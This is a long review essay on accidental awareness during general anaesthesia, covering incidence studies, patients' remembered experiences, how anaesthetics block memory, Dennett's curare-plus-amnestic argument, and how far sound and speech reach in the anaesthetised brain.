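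The best recent interview data come from obstetric patients. Odor and colleagues questioned 3,115 patients in 72 English hospitals three times over 30 days and confirmed 12 cases, or 1 in 256 across all obstetric surgery (95% confidence interval 1 in 149 to 1 in 500). *Accidental Awareness Under General Anesthesia During Cesarean Section* (Sobot Novakovic, Cuk and colleagues, 2023) found that 12 of 1,161 women in Bosnia and Herzegovina (1.03%) reported a memory from after induction. The audit's rate for Caesareans is about a third of the English interview rate, a far smaller gap than in any other group in the table. Neither study explains why these patients report awareness without being asked so much more readily than others do.

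Some figures fall well outside the usual range. Tamire, Demelash and colleagues (2019), in *Magnitude and Associated Factors of Awareness with Recall under General Anesthesia*, reported 8.2% among 1,065 patients in four Ethiopian hospitals, where nearly half the operations were emergencies and no monitor measured depth of anaesthesia. This figure is unreliable, though the true rate there may well be high. The interviewers saw each patient only once and did not follow up positive answers in detail. The 8.2% also equals the sum of the patients who reported voices, pain and the breathing tube, although the study's definition required at least two such memories per patient. At the low end, *A 7-Year Retrospective Multisource Analysis on the Incidence of Anesthesia Awareness* found two cases among 21,099 cancer patients by searching existing records, a rate close to the audit's.

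### Why so few patients volunteer a report

The reported rate of awareness depends partly on how patients are questioned. Mashour and colleagues found awareness in 0.1% of patients with a Brice interview but in only 0.02% when staff asked generally about problems with the anaesthetic. The randomised comparison *Detection method of intraoperative awareness* found a rate of 0.6% with Brice questions and no cases with a question about satisfaction. (The 0.6% fell to 0.4% at a second interview a day later, the opposite of what Sandin's team saw, but the study was small.) Pollard and colleagues, however, found only about 1 case in 14,600 using a version of the Brice interview within 48 hours of surgery.

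Cook and Pandit suggest that patients who do remember may stay silent because the experience was too trivial to mention or too traumatic. One patient who answered yes at interview didn't want to discuss it further because he thought it so unimportant. Several people who contacted the audit had avoided anything to do with anaesthesia for decades, and one had feared ridicule. A quarter of the audit's confirmed or possible cases came to light a year or more after the operation, often while the patient was preparing for another.

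Patients' reluctance to tell staff probably isn't the main cause of the gap. In a study by Samuelsson and colleagues, about half of the patients who remembered awareness had told hospital staff, so reluctance would explain only a factor of two in a 20- to 40-fold gap. The audit must also have missed some reports that staff did receive. Repeated questions in interviews may also create some false memories. Pandit and colleagues regard this as an open question for the Brice interview, but think it unlikely for volunteered reports, because patients rarely know enough about an operation to invent the details.

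How a trial counts cases of awareness can limit what it shows. In the B-Free trial, published in 2025, 20 North American heart surgery centres alternated every four weeks between policies of giving and withholding benzodiazepines. None of the 19,768 patients volunteered a report of awareness. Guo and colleagues calculate that interviews should have found 80 to 300 cases, whereas only about one patient should have volunteered a report. The latter estimate uses the audit's overall rate, but even the audit's rate for heart and chest surgery predicts only two or three such reports. So the trial can't show whether benzodiazepines prevent awareness or only stop patients remembering it.

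It is also unclear whether anaesthesia given entirely by vein carries a higher risk of awareness than inhaled anaesthesia. The intravenous method accounted for 18% of the audit's cases but only 8% of general anaesthetics. THRIVE, a trial of 13,000 patients, was designed to compare the two, but it was still running when *ETHER*, a proposal for a European data network, was published.

### What patients remember

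Among the audit's 141 cases, 42% of patients remembered being unable to move, 41% being unable to communicate, and 37% hearing voices or other noise. Patients remembered touch without pain in 21% of cases, the insertion of the breathing tube in 21%, pain in 18%, and suffocation or being unable to breathe in 11%. Most accounts were fragmentary, with a median of two such experiences per patient. Pain was more common in Samuelsson's 46 cases (46%), and patients also reported fear (54%) and panic (43%).

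One patient in the audit overheard the surgeons discussing where to cut, felt interested rather than worried, and later repeated exactly what they had said. Such a case proves that connected consciousness can occur during an intended general anaesthetic, and that a memory formed under the drugs can survive. Another patient heard everything, felt the incision without pain, and described "being alive only in the head", as if in a crypt. This patient developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Two others, unable to move, believed they were already dead.

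*The 5th National Audit Project (NAP5) on accidental awareness during general anaesthesia* (2014) found that three quarters of the episodes lasted less than five minutes, but 51% of patients were distressed at the time and 41% suffered longer-term harm. Distress was most common in patients who felt both pain and paralysis (17 of 22). Distress also strongly predicted later harm. Of the 70 distressed patients, 55 later had moderate or severe effects such as flashbacks, nightmares or fear of another anaesthetic, compared with 2 of the 68 others. The panel usually assessed harm when the patient first reported the episode, so some effects may have faded later and others may not yet have appeared.

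Estimates of how many aware patients develop PTSD range from none to 70%, and the high estimates come from very small groups. In one study, 5 of 7 aware patients had PTSD, compared with 3 of 25 similar patients who had not been aware. A pooled estimate is around 15%. Guo and colleagues note that older studies did not always distinguish questionnaire symptoms from a clinical diagnosis, and that recent studies generally find lower rates. In the obstetric study, 4 of the 12 aware patients had a provisional diagnosis of PTSD.

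How patients understood what was happening seems to have mattered as much as what they felt. One patient felt abdominal pain and could not move or speak, but was not greatly worried by the paralysis because they knew it was part of the anaesthetic. Another was mistakenly given a paralysing drug too early and feared a stroke until the anaesthetist said, "I know what's happening and I can fix it". The lasting effects were minimal. Pandit and colleagues also cite experiments in which informed volunteers tolerated paralysis without distress, although being unable to breathe still upset them.

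What a patient experiences under a failing anaesthetic therefore need not be dim or painless. In Samuelsson's study, two thirds of the patients had tried to communicate, whereas patients in forearm studies usually lie still until someone speaks to them. But the remembered cases are a biased sample. People recall meaningful, well-organised events better than disjointed ones, and fear can make a memory unusually vivid. Forgotten episodes may therefore have been briefer, vaguer or calmer on average, though we can't tell from the reports whether they were.

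### Underdosing and unexplained cases

Patients who remember being aware were often inadequately anaesthetised at the time, and those cases don't count against the hypothesis that general anaesthesia abolishes experience. In the 5th National Audit Project, about 47% of cases arose at induction, when the drugs are taking effect, and 18% at emergence, when they are wearing off. Palmer, O'Sullivan and Radcliffe, in the project's *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, found that 85% of the patients who became aware during emergence had been awake and paralysed. One patient dreamt of being paralysed during surgery, and the record showed that the vaporiser had been off for about as long as the dream seemed to last.

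The cases from the middle of the operation, a third of the total, are harder to explain. The panel could find no cause for a quarter of them. Sandhu and Dash describe a man under sevoflurane and nitrous oxide who heard the saw and felt the surgeon open his chest. His BIS was 47, well inside the recommended range. They also cite a trial of 2,000 high-risk patients in which some remembered being aware even though their BIS and exhaled anaesthetic concentration were both on target. If meeting either target makes an anaesthetic adequate, then an adequate anaesthetic does not always abolish experience.

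Closer control of the dose may still help. In the B-Aware trial of about 2,500 high-risk patients, 0.17% remembered being aware when anaesthetists used BIS to guide the dose, compared with 0.91% under routine care. This result fits both hypotheses. The trial measured only what patients remembered, so more anaesthetic may have prevented the experience or only the memory of it.

### Responders compared with patients who remember

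In the two forearm cohorts from routine practice, 5% to 11% of patients responded just after intubation. Interview studies find that 0.1% to 0.2% of patients remember awareness. Together, these rates imply between 25 and 110 responders for every patient who remembers. The audit's rate of volunteered reports, 1 in 19,600, implies roughly 1,000 to 2,200 responders for every report.

These ratios are rough, because the two kinds of study differ in patients, drugs and timing. The 11% comes from adults under 40, who respond more often than older patients. Everyone in the forearm cohorts had just had a tube put into the windpipe, whereas interview studies include patients who had neither a tube nor a blocker. The forearm figures cover about two minutes, while an interview covers everything from falling asleep to waking up. If only half of remembered cases date from induction, as in the audit, the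 ratio for induction would be about twice as high. But a few responders may have squeezed without consciously hearing the command, which would make the ratio too high.

A better comparison counts responses and memories in the same patients. The two cohorts had 49 responders between them, and none remembered the commands. Assuming the researchers questioned all 49 afterwards, the true proportion of responders who remember could still be as high as about 6%. Tamire and colleagues cite a trial in which 30 patients received the opioid fentanyl and one of three doses of etomidate before intubation. The response rate was 80% on the lowest dose, 70% on the middle dose and 20% on the highest. If the groups were equal in size, 17 patients responded, and only one of them remembered being aware.

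In children, the gap between forearm responses and recall may disappear. Wang and colleagues put the rate of forearm responses in children at about 1%, similar to the rate of recall in interviews, and note that nobody understands why children differ from adults. If the memories are genuine, a recall rate gives a rough minimum for how often patients are conscious during surgery, but it can't be multiplied by a fixed factor to estimate how often they have experiences they later forget.

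## How anaesthetics block memory

A patient who obeys commands during an isolated forearm test may later forget them because memory can fail at several stages. Her brain first has to encode the event, turning what she hears or feels into a pattern of activity that lasts at least briefly. It then has to consolidate that pattern over minutes and hours, largely by strengthening connections between neurons in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. Finally, she has to retrieve the memory when somebody asks about it. Anaesthetics can interfere with any of these stages, and the drugs differ in which stage they disrupt most.

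Thiopental, an older barbiturate, and dexmedetomidine seem to act mainly on encoding, by making people too drowsy to take much in. Propofol and midazolam seem to let people take information in but stop them from consolidating it. Lindsay, Adapa and colleagues (2025), in *The amnesic effects of propofol on functional connectivity in the hippocampus*, draw this contrast from earlier volunteer experiments by Veselis and colleagues. In those experiments, at doses too low to make people unresponsive, propofol and midazolam caused profound amnesia, thiopental and dexmedetomidine caused only mild amnesia, and the opioid fentanyl caused almost none.

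Because consolidation takes time, a drug might even remove memories of things people experienced before it entered their blood. *Propofol Modulates Early Memory Consolidation in Humans* reports that people recalled emotionally neutral material less well if they had learned it shortly before general anaesthesia with propofol, and estimates that the effect may reach back as far as 30 to 60 minutes. Earlier research had found no convincing evidence of this, so the result needs repeating.

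Retrieval is harder to isolate, because researchers have to test it while the drug is acting. In *Effects of ketamine on brain function during metacognition of episodic memory*, for example, volunteers study words before the infusion and try to recognise them during it. In surgical patients, a drug's effect on retrieval matters mainly in the recovery room, while some of the anaesthetic is still in the body.

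### Etomidate and the alpha-5 receptor

The best-understood case is etomidate, which acts almost exclusively on GABA-A receptors. Each receptor has five subunits, and the brain makes a couple of dozen combinations. Receptors with an alpha-5 subunit are most common in the hippocampus. Many sit outside the synapses, where they let through a small, steady chloride current. Neuroscientists call this current's effect tonic inhibition, to distinguish it from the brief pulses of inhibition at synapses.

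In the standard account, tonic inhibition impairs memory by weakening long-term potentiation (LTP), the lasting strengthening of a synapse after intense activity. LTP begins when the receiving neuron becomes excited enough for its NMDA receptors to let calcium in. Etomidate increases the tonic current, which makes the neuron harder to excite, so less calcium enters and the synapse does not strengthen. *Disinhibition, an emerging pharmacology of learning and memory* describes evidence that alpha-5 receptors set the threshold for LTP. A slow train of electrical pulses weakened synapses in hippocampal slices from normal mice, but strengthened them in slices from mice without these receptors.

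Cheng, Martin and colleagues (2006), in *α5GABAA Receptors Mediate the Amnestic But Not Sedative-Hypnotic Effects*, gave etomidate to both kinds of mice. In the normal ones it reduced LTP in hippocampal slices and impaired learning in the living animal, at similar concentrations. It did neither in the mice without alpha-5. Those mice were not resistant to etomidate in general, however. The drug affected their balance on a rotating rod, their spontaneous movement and their righting reflex about as much as it did in normal mice. (A mouse that has lost its righting reflex no longer rolls back onto its feet, which is the usual stand-in for unconsciousness in rodents.)

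If etomidate caused amnesia only by making mice unconscious, a mutation that protected their memory should also have preserved their righting reflex. It didn't, so the two effects must depend at least partly on different receptors. The amnesia hypothesis needs a common anaesthetic to be able to block memory in an awake animal, and this result shows that etomidate can. But it also shows that at higher doses etomidate has effects that don't depend on this memory mechanism. The experiment separates amnesia only from unresponsiveness, because the loss of the righting reflex doesn't show whether a mouse still has any experience.

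Later work has supported the role of alpha-5 but not the standard account of where it acts. Robert Pearce's laboratory removed alpha-5 only from pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the hippocampus, and found that etomidate could still block LTP. According to a summary from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2019), tonic inhibition of pyramidal neurons is therefore not the mechanism, and the results suggest that receptors on other cells are responsible.

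The same laboratory then tested memory in living mice in *Control of contextual memory through interneuronal α5-GABAA receptors* (Zhu, Abdulzahir and colleagues, 2023). On the first day, the researchers injected each mouse with etomidate (7 mg/kg) or saline, then let it explore an unfamiliar box. On the second day, with no drug, the mouse received a shock as soon as it entered the box. On the third day, they measured how much it froze there. A mouse can't connect such an immediate shock with the box unless it remembers the box from the day before, so freezing shows that the memory survived.

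Etomidate reduced freezing in normal mice, but not in mice lacking alpha-5 on pyramidal neurons or in mice lacking it on interneurons, the inhibitory cells that regulate pyramidal neurons. The pyramidal-neuron mutants are better evidence that the drug's effects on memory and sedation are separate, because etomidate sedated them as much as it did normal mice. It sedated the interneuron mutants less, which might partly explain their better memory.

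Recordings from the hippocampus gave clearer evidence for the interneurons' role. Zhu and colleagues measured the proportion of active cells that were place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Etomidate cut this proportion from 22% to 2% in normal mice, but only from 19% to 12% in the interneuron mutants. In the pyramidal-neuron mutants it fell from 18% to 7%, a drop not distinguishable from that in normal mice, though there were only four of these mutants. It is unclear why the pyramidal-neuron mutants still remembered the box, but Zhu and colleagues suspect that they relied on brain regions outside the hippocampus.

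Other anaesthetics block memory in other ways. *Mapping the contribution of β3-containing GABAA receptors* attributes the amnesia caused by isoflurane and by diazepam, a benzodiazepine, to receptors containing the alpha-1 subunit. According to *Benzodiazepine-induced anterograde amnesia*, deleting alpha-5 did not protect mice from amnesia caused by benzodiazepines. So although the etomidate experiments establish that amnesia and unresponsiveness can occur separately, they don't explain how midazolam causes amnesia.

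Etomidate's effect on memory can also outlast the drug. *Targeting γ-aminobutyric acid type A receptors to mitigate perioperative neurocognitive disorders* reports that a sedative dose of 8 mg/kg impaired recognition memory in mice for up to 72 hours. If anything similar happens in people, it is another reason not to rely on a single interview soon after surgery.

### Amnesia in people who can still answer

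People also lose memory before they lose responsiveness, as the talking endoscopy patients on midazolam show, but the amnesia is not dependable. In *Amnesia after Midazolam and Ketamine Sedation in Children*, many children forgot their dental treatment, but others described it in detail, including the discomfort. Amnesia was less common under minimal than moderate sedation.

For inhaled drugs, *Cognitive Performance during Anesthesia* (1994) clearly shows memory failing before comprehension, although it had only seven volunteers. They listened for words belonging to a given category while breathing isoflurane. At 0.2%, they could still pick out the words, but their short-term memory was worse. At 0.4%, roughly a third of the minimum alveolar concentration, and with electrical stimulation to imitate the arousing effect of surgery, they identified 63% of the target words. After recovery, they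 could not tell those words from new ones better than chance. The researchers found no sign of learning at 0.8%.

Lindsay and colleagues studied what happens in the brain at such doses by giving 25 healthy volunteers a low-dose propofol infusion. The target concentration was 1.2 micrograms per millilitre of plasma, but blood samples averaged only 0.70. The volunteers heard words and pressed a button to classify each as living or non-living. At least 30 minutes after the infusion stopped, they heard old and new words and had to say which they had heard before.

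The team scored memory with an index called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the proportion of old words that the volunteer recognises, F is the proportion of new words that she wrongly calls old, and z converts each proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A score of zero means she can't tell old words from new. The average score was 1.00 for words heard before the propofol and 0.26 for words heard during it.

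Most volunteers had nevertheless kept doing the task. The median volunteer failed to answer in time on 2.5% of words, although one person never answered at all. Average response time rose only from 1.11 to 1.23 seconds. The effect on memory was 1.60 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 for response time and 0.23 for the error rate.

In brain scans taken at rest, straight after the task, activity in the hippocampus rose and fell less closely with activity in the precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the parietal lobe. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that propofol disrupts consolidation by interrupting communication between the two regions. This is plausible but far from established. When the team took individual memory scores into account, the reduction no longer appeared for the hippocampus as a whole, only for some of its subdivisions, which are very small for a scanner recording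 in 3 mm blocks. The behavioural result is much more secure. Participants understood words and made decisions about them, but half an hour later they had forgotten most of the words.

### How little absent recall proves

A failure to remember surgery counts against having experienced it only to the extent that a person who did experience it would have remembered. Suppose an anaesthetist thinks there was a 10% chance that her patient was conscious just after intubation, and then learns that the patient remembers nothing. Going by the forearm cohorts, probably no more than about 6% of conscious patients would remember. At least 94% of conscious patients would therefore also have remembered nothing, and Bayes' rule gives a revised probability of

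(0.10 × 0.94) ÷ (0.10 × 0.94 + 0.90) ≈ 0.095

If the patient remembers nothing, the anaesthetist's probability that the patient was conscious should fall from 10% to about 9.5%. If the patient had received only a paralysing drug, and nine out of ten conscious patients would have remembered, the same lack of memory would have lowered the probability from 10% to about 1%. If amnesia were complete, as it would be for an emulated brain restored to a state saved before the procedure, the probability would not change.

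The 6% comes from people who answered a few commands and may not apply to someone who was terrified for an hour, since fear can strengthen memory. Remembering nothing is therefore somewhat better evidence against prolonged distress than against a brief or calm episode. The difference depends on the drug, because fentanyl alone would leave most people able to remember, while midazolam or propofol might not.

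### Learning without recall

Since conscious recall reveals so little, researchers have also looked for implicit memory, in which information a person doesn't consciously recall still affects their later performance. They might play the word "cushion" through headphones during surgery and later ask the patient to complete "cus" with the first word that comes to mind. If patients who heard "cushion" choose it more often than patients who didn't, some trace of the word has survived.

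Linassi, Obert and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Memory and Anesthesia*, reviewed 61 such studies, which covered 3,906 patients in 119 cohorts and reported implicit memory in 43 of the cohorts. That 36% is a share of cohorts, not of patients. If no patient had formed implicit memories and each cohort had a 5% chance of a false positive, about six cohorts would have tested positive. The excess is large, though selective publication and the use of several tests per patient could account for some of it.

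Under general anaesthesia, 42 of 103 cohorts showed implicit memory, compared with 1 of 16 under deep sedation. This may be because nearly all of the general anaesthesia cohorts received neuromuscular blockers, which make it possible to operate under a lighter anaesthetic, while the deeply sedated cohorts received none. Many of the sedated patients also had no surgery to rouse them. Sicker patients had about 3.5 times the odds of implicit memory, possibly because anaesthetists give them lighter doses. Benzodiazepines before general anaesthesia were associated with odds about a third as high.

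Implicit memory doesn't prove that the patient experienced the words. Awake people can respond faster to a word after seeing it flashed too briefly to notice, so a word can leave a trace without the person consciously perceiving it. Some kinds of learning also don't need the hippocampus, and Linassi and colleagues assign a central role in implicit memory to the amygdala, a neighbouring structure involved in emotion. But implicit memory doesn't rule experience out either, because if the anaesthetic was light, the patient may have heard the words consciously and forgotten hearing them.

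A negative test is also inconclusive. An earlier analysis of Lindsay and colleagues' volunteers found no detectable implicit memory for the words they had heard on propofol, although most of the volunteers had pressed buttons in response to those words. Someone can evidently hear a word, understand it and act on it, and still show no trace of it on either kind of test.

### Dennett's paralysing amnestic

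In *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asks how anyone knows that general anaesthesia does more than paralyse patients and make them forget. He begins with a real case from the 1940s, when some doctors mistook curare, which paralyses the muscles, for a general anaesthetic and performed major surgery under it. Their patients lay still and afterwards complained that they had felt every cut. The doctors did not believe them, perhaps because most of the patients were infants and small children, until one doctor took curare himself in a careful test and confirmed their accounts.

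Dennett then imagines adding an amnestic to the curare. The amnestic would leave experience and memory intact for some hours, then erase all memory of those hours. A patient on "curare-cum-amnestic" would feel the whole operation without being able to signal, and would wake with no complaint. Most people would refuse it as a substitute for anaesthesia, even if it were cheaper and safer. Since patients would lie still during surgery and remember nothing afterwards on either this mixture or a real anaesthetic, stillness and amnesia can't show that the drugs in actual use are real anaesthetics.

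The comparison with real practice was plausible, because anaesthetists already used curare-like drugs routinely and some of their other drugs caused amnesia. One told Dennett that when they suspected a patient had been awake, they sometimes gave scopolamine, an amnestic, "to get us off the hook". Dennett accepted that very deep anaesthesia, which shuts down almost the entire nervous system, abolishes experience beyond reasonable doubt. But it was dangerous, and anaesthetists were moving towards lighter doses supplemented with other drugs.

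Dennett argued that to show anaesthetics prevent pain, we need evidence about what the drugs do inside the brain and a theory of what pain requires. He did not conclude that surgical patients are in agony. But he rejected the reply that unconscious people feel no pain, because he thought that without an independent account of consciousness, nobody can tell unconsciousness from some strange form of paralysis.

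Dennett's own answer was that general anaesthetics suppress the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem that arouses the cortex. Signals from the wound still reach the cortex, but their effects die out instead of spreading, so the brain never finishes analysing them. Dennett held that pain is the outcome of such analysis, and concluded that anaesthetics do prevent pain, not just the memory of it. The weakness of this argument is that it depends on his theory of pain. If a raw feeling can exist before the brain has recognised it as pain, evidence of interrupted analysis is not enough to show that the patient feels nothing. The answer also does not cover ketamine, which Dennett acknowledged does not suppress the reticular formation.

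### Observations that could refute it

Dennett thought that his imaginary state could in principle be detected. He suggested that electrodes on a paralysed patient's motor neurons could operate a signalling device. Michael Tunstall's cuff, introduced a year earlier, serves the same purpose with much simpler equipment.

The idea that anaesthetics are curare plus an amnestic is false if taken literally. If it were true, patients with a free hand would use it, and patients given no paralysing drug would scream. But most patients in the forearm cohorts did not respond even when told to, and none of Pandit's unparalysed patients moved on command.

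A more careful version, consistent with these results, is that anaesthetics prevent memory and also stop people from acting, without paralysing their muscles, while experience continues. The patient might have lost the ability to start a movement, or the wish to. Conscious Entities (2013), a philosophy of mind blog, raises the possibility that some drugs only stop patients caring about pain, and Dennett describes people on morphine who say the pain is as intense as ever but they no longer mind it. Opponents can appeal to the order in which functions fail as the dose rises, to changes in the brain outside its memory systems, and to reports taken before the patient has had time to forget.

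As the dose rises, anaesthetics block memory before they block responsiveness, so the higher doses must do something that the amnesic doses don't. The mice without alpha-5 show that this extra effect doesn't depend on etomidate's action on memory. This refutes the claim that anaesthetics only block memory, but it doesn't show that the extra effect ends experience. Because amnesia comes first, a patient's lack of memory isn't evidence either way about whether they had experiences while unresponsive.

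Evidence from brain circuits is stronger. People with damage confined to the hippocampus can be almost unable to form new memories of events, yet they have normal short-term memory and are obviously conscious. If propofol blocked only memory, a patient on a surgical dose would resemble them. Instead she stops responding, and Kordas reviews evidence that propofol also weakens communication among the frontal and parietal regions of the cortex and between the cortex and the thalamus, while sparing much of the early processing of sound and sight. (Recordings from the hippocampus during speech can test how far the memory system itself keeps working.)

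These changes indicate an absence of experience only if experience depends on the affected circuits. Researchers support that assumption by comparing states in which people report experiences with states in which they report none. If amnesia has produced some of the blank reports, researchers will have classified forgotten experience as no experience, and a brain measure based on the comparison will contain the same error. The circuit evidence makes the amnesia hypothesis much less likely, but its strength depends on the quality of the reports.

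Researchers can improve those reports by asking for them immediately. If propofol and midazolam act mainly after encoding, a person should be able to answer a question seconds after an event that she could not answer an hour later. The isoflurane volunteers did this when they picked out words that they later failed to recognise. If people can't answer under the drug, researchers can use serial awakening, which means waking them repeatedly and asking what they experienced just before. If people woken from surgical doses regularly described pain that they had forgotten an hour later, that would be strong evidence against the abolition hypothesis. If they almost never described anything, the amnesia hypothesis could be true only if the drug erased experiences within seconds.

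Dennett discusses the neurophysiologist Mary Brazier's suggestion that anaesthesia might work through continuous amnesia, in which patients forget each moment as it passes. Each experience would be gone before the patient could report it. She also could not remember the beginning of a sentence by its end, or notice that a pain had lasted, and Dennett thinks a pain she never recognises is not a pain. Someone who disagrees could still suppose that she suffers in disconnected instants, each forgotten before she can react. No report could refute this, because giving a report takes memory. But one could suspect the same of dreamless sleep, so this gives no particular reason to doubt anaesthetics.

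## How far sound and speech get in the anaesthetised brain

If anaesthetics blocked only memory, the rest of the brain should process a spoken sentence much as it does when the patient is awake. Researchers can test this by playing sounds during anaesthesia and recording how far into the brain the response travels, which doesn't require the patient to squeeze a hand or remember anything. Under propofol, most such recordings show the response fading beyond the auditory cortex. In 2026, however, neurosurgeons reported that neurons in the hippocampus still responded to the meaning of words.

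### From the ear to the association cortex

Signals from the ear pass through relays in the brainstem, midbrain and thalamus before they reach the primary auditory cortex, which in people lies on a fold of the temporal lobe called Heschl's gyrus. Neighbouring auditory areas analyse the signals further, and association areas in the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes combine them with other information.

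Anaesthetics alter the signal at the first relay, the cochlear nucleus in the brainstem. Gosselin, Bagur and Bathellier (2024), in *Massive perturbation of sound representations by anesthesia in the auditory brainstem*, followed individual neurons there in animals that were awake and then under isoflurane or a mixture of ketamine and medetomidine. The drugs changed the size of the neurons' responses and often their direction, so a sound that had excited a neuron might now inhibit it. A decoder, a program that identifies the sound being played from neural activity, failed under anaesthesia if it had been trained on waking activity. The neurons as a group still carried almost as much information about the sounds, but in a different pattern, which areas further along may not be able to use.

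Brain imaging in mice shows that anaesthesia sharply reduces the response to sound on the way to the cortex. *Whole-brain responses to visual and auditory stimuli* reports that the midbrain, thalamus and auditory cortex responded strongly to sound in awake mice. In anaesthetised mice, only the midbrain relay responded measurably, and only half as strongly as in awake mice. Such scans track blood flow, so they can miss weak neural activity.

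Electrodes inside the skull are more sensitive, and in people they show that the auditory cortex still responds. Krom, Marmelshtein and Gelbard-Sagiv (2020), in *Anesthesia-induced loss of consciousness disrupts auditory responses beyond primary cortex*, played sounds to patients and recorded their brain activity as a gradually increasing propofol infusion took them from wakefulness to light anaesthesia. As the title indicates, the disruption was mainly beyond the primary cortex. A Cognitive Neuroscience Society conference abstract describes a similar result in 13 people with epilepsy. Rhythmic sounds set off activity in a wide network around the primary auditory cortex when the patients were awake, but only in a few isolated spots under propofol.

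Recordings from two macaques on propofol suggest that the response to sound drops sharply beyond the auditory cortex. The researchers played one tone on its own and another with a puff of air to the face. According to Neuroscience News, the response in the alpha and beta frequency bands was weaker in the auditory cortex and almost absent in every higher area. One of the researchers said the team had expected a more gradual loss. Kordas describes another experiment with two macaques, in which neurons in touch and movement areas had responded to both touch and sound. Once the animals stopped responding on propofol, these neurons responded mostly to touch.

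*GABAA Receptor in the Thalamic Specific Relay System* cites two brain-imaging studies that disagree about where the brain's response to sound stops. In one, words from a memory task activated the primary auditory cortex of people under deep propofol sedation, but not the frontal areas that normally take part. In the other, complex sounds still activated auditory association cortex during anaesthesia.

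The kind of sound used may explain part of the disagreement. Kordas reports that as propofol takes effect, people stop responding to clicks before they stop responding to speech. Experiments that use only beeps may therefore underestimate how far a familiar voice gets in the anaesthetised brain.

### The local-global test

A brain area can respond to a sound without registering that the sound breaks a pattern. The local-global test measures how much of a pattern the brain has picked up. *Arousal State-Dependence of Interactions Between Short- and Long-Term Auditory Novelty Responses* sets out the design. Researchers play groups of five sounds, in which either all five are the same (xxxxx) or the last one differs (xxxxy). The odd last sound is a local deviant, because it breaks a pattern that began a fraction of a second earlier. A global deviant is a group that is rare in the series as a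 whole. By changing which group is rare, researchers can separate the two kinds of surprise:

| Group | When xxxxx is common and xxxxy rare | When xxxxy is common and xxxxx rare |
|---|---|---|
| xxxxx | No surprise | Global surprise only |
| xxxxy | Local and global surprise | Local surprise only |

Fatigue alone may explain a local response. Neurons that have just responded to x four times respond less to a fifth x, so a y in its place stands out. Fatigue can't explain a response to a rare xxxxx, which contains no change. To register that sequence as unusual, the brain has to keep track of the sounds it has heard over the past several seconds.

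In *Auditory Predictive Coding across Awareness States under Anesthesia*, Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues (2018) gave the test to neurosurgery patients with electrodes in their brains, as propofol first sedated them and then made them unresponsive. The researchers concluded that a global response is a sign of awareness but that its absence is not a sign of unconsciousness. The later study *Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep* reports that propofol suppresses the global response at doses too low to make people unresponsive. A patient without one may therefore still hear and answer.

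Local responses, by contrast, shrank sharply in areas beyond the auditory cortex when patients lost consciousness, and Nourski and colleagues suggest using this change as a marter of loss of consciousness. But they inferred loss of consciousness from unresponsiveness, so the marker may show only when patients stop answering.

Strauss (2015), *Disruption of hierarchical predictive coding*, found that the global response vanished in sleeping volunteers, while the local one persisted in an incomplete form through light sleep and REM sleep. People woken from REM sleep often say they were dreaming, so a person can evidently have vivid experiences while her brain fails to register that a pattern of sounds has changed. A missing global response is therefore evidence of disconnection from the outside world, not of an absence of experience.

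A sound can also evoke a prolonged response in an anaesthetised cortex. Bohórquez, Malmierca and Hockley (2025), in *Do auditory deviants evoke cortical state changes under anaesthesia?*, recorded from five rats under urethane, an anaesthetic for laboratory animals. A deviant tone produced an early response and then a prolonged one that either happened in full or not at all. The experiment was small, but it shows that the fading of responses in higher areas need not mean that every sound has only a minor effect on the cortex.

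### Tones and podcasts in the hippocampus

The hippocampus is many connections away from the ear, so one would expect sound to stop reaching it early under anaesthesia. Katlowitz and colleagues tested this in *Plasticity and Language in the Anesthetized Human Hippocampus*, which *Nature* published in May 2026 with the referees' reports and the replies to them.

The patients were having part of a temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy. Particle.news' *Under Anesthesia, the Human Hippocampus Parses Language and Anticipates Words* reports that there were seven of them. The surgeon first removed the outer part of the lobe to reach the hippocampus. With the patients' prior consent, the team then paused the operation for about 30 minutes and inserted a Neuropixels probe, a thin shank with hundreds of recording sites that can pick up many single neurons at once. Afterwards the surgeon removed the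 hippocampus as planned.

All the patients were on propofol, with BIS between 45 and 60. The recordings took place several hours after induction and several hours before the operation ended. Nobody was inserting a breathing tube or cutting during the pause, so these patients were receiving much less stimulation than those who squeezed a researcher's hand just after intubation.

In the main tone experiment, the team played two patients 300 brief high or low tones, with one pitch making up only a fifth of them. Halfway through, the team swapped which pitch was rare, so that a neuron that responded more to high tones would not be mistaken for one that detected rare tones. Using the neurons' firing, a decoder correctly classified tones as high or low about 65% of the time, but as rare or common only 52 to 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Over about ten minutes, it became better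 at recognising rare tones and worse at telling high from low.

Four patients heard podcasts. To relate firing to meaning, Katlowitz and colleagues represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words with similar meanings. They used these numbers to predict how fast each neuron would fire. In all four patients the predictions were better than chance, even for words not used to build the model. Many neurons also distinguished several categories of meaning or parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs.

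The team then used GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate how surprising each word was given the words before it. On average, neurons fired more for surprising words. A neuron's firing during one word was also related to the meanings of words the patient had not heard yet.

For comparison, the team played the same podcasts to ten awake people, using microwires instead of Neuropixels probes. The results were similar:

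| | Tones, on propofol | Podcasts, on propofol | Podcasts, awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Neurons | 150 | 375 | 356 |
| Result | Rare tones recognised 52 to 56% of the time | Firing related to surprise in 246 neurons (66%) | Firing related to surprise in 245 neurons (69%) |
| Average correlation with surprise | Not applicable | 0.06 | 0.04 |

These correlations are very small. At a correlation of 0.06, how surprising a word is accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in a typical neuron's firing (0.06² = 0.0036). Statistical tests can still detect the effect because each patient heard thousands of words, but a detectable relationship between firing and language is far from showing that the patient followed the story.

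Particle.news reports that the patients had no memory when asked afterwards.

### The referees' objections

The referees thought the recordings were extraordinary, but one wrote that the data did not support the conclusions. The original manuscript had language recordings from only two patients and none from anyone awake. The team added two more anaesthetised patients and the ten awake ones. Three people took part in both conditions, and Katlowitz and colleagues say all the major findings held in those three. This answers the objection reasonably well, although the two kinds of electrode would not have recorded the same neurons.

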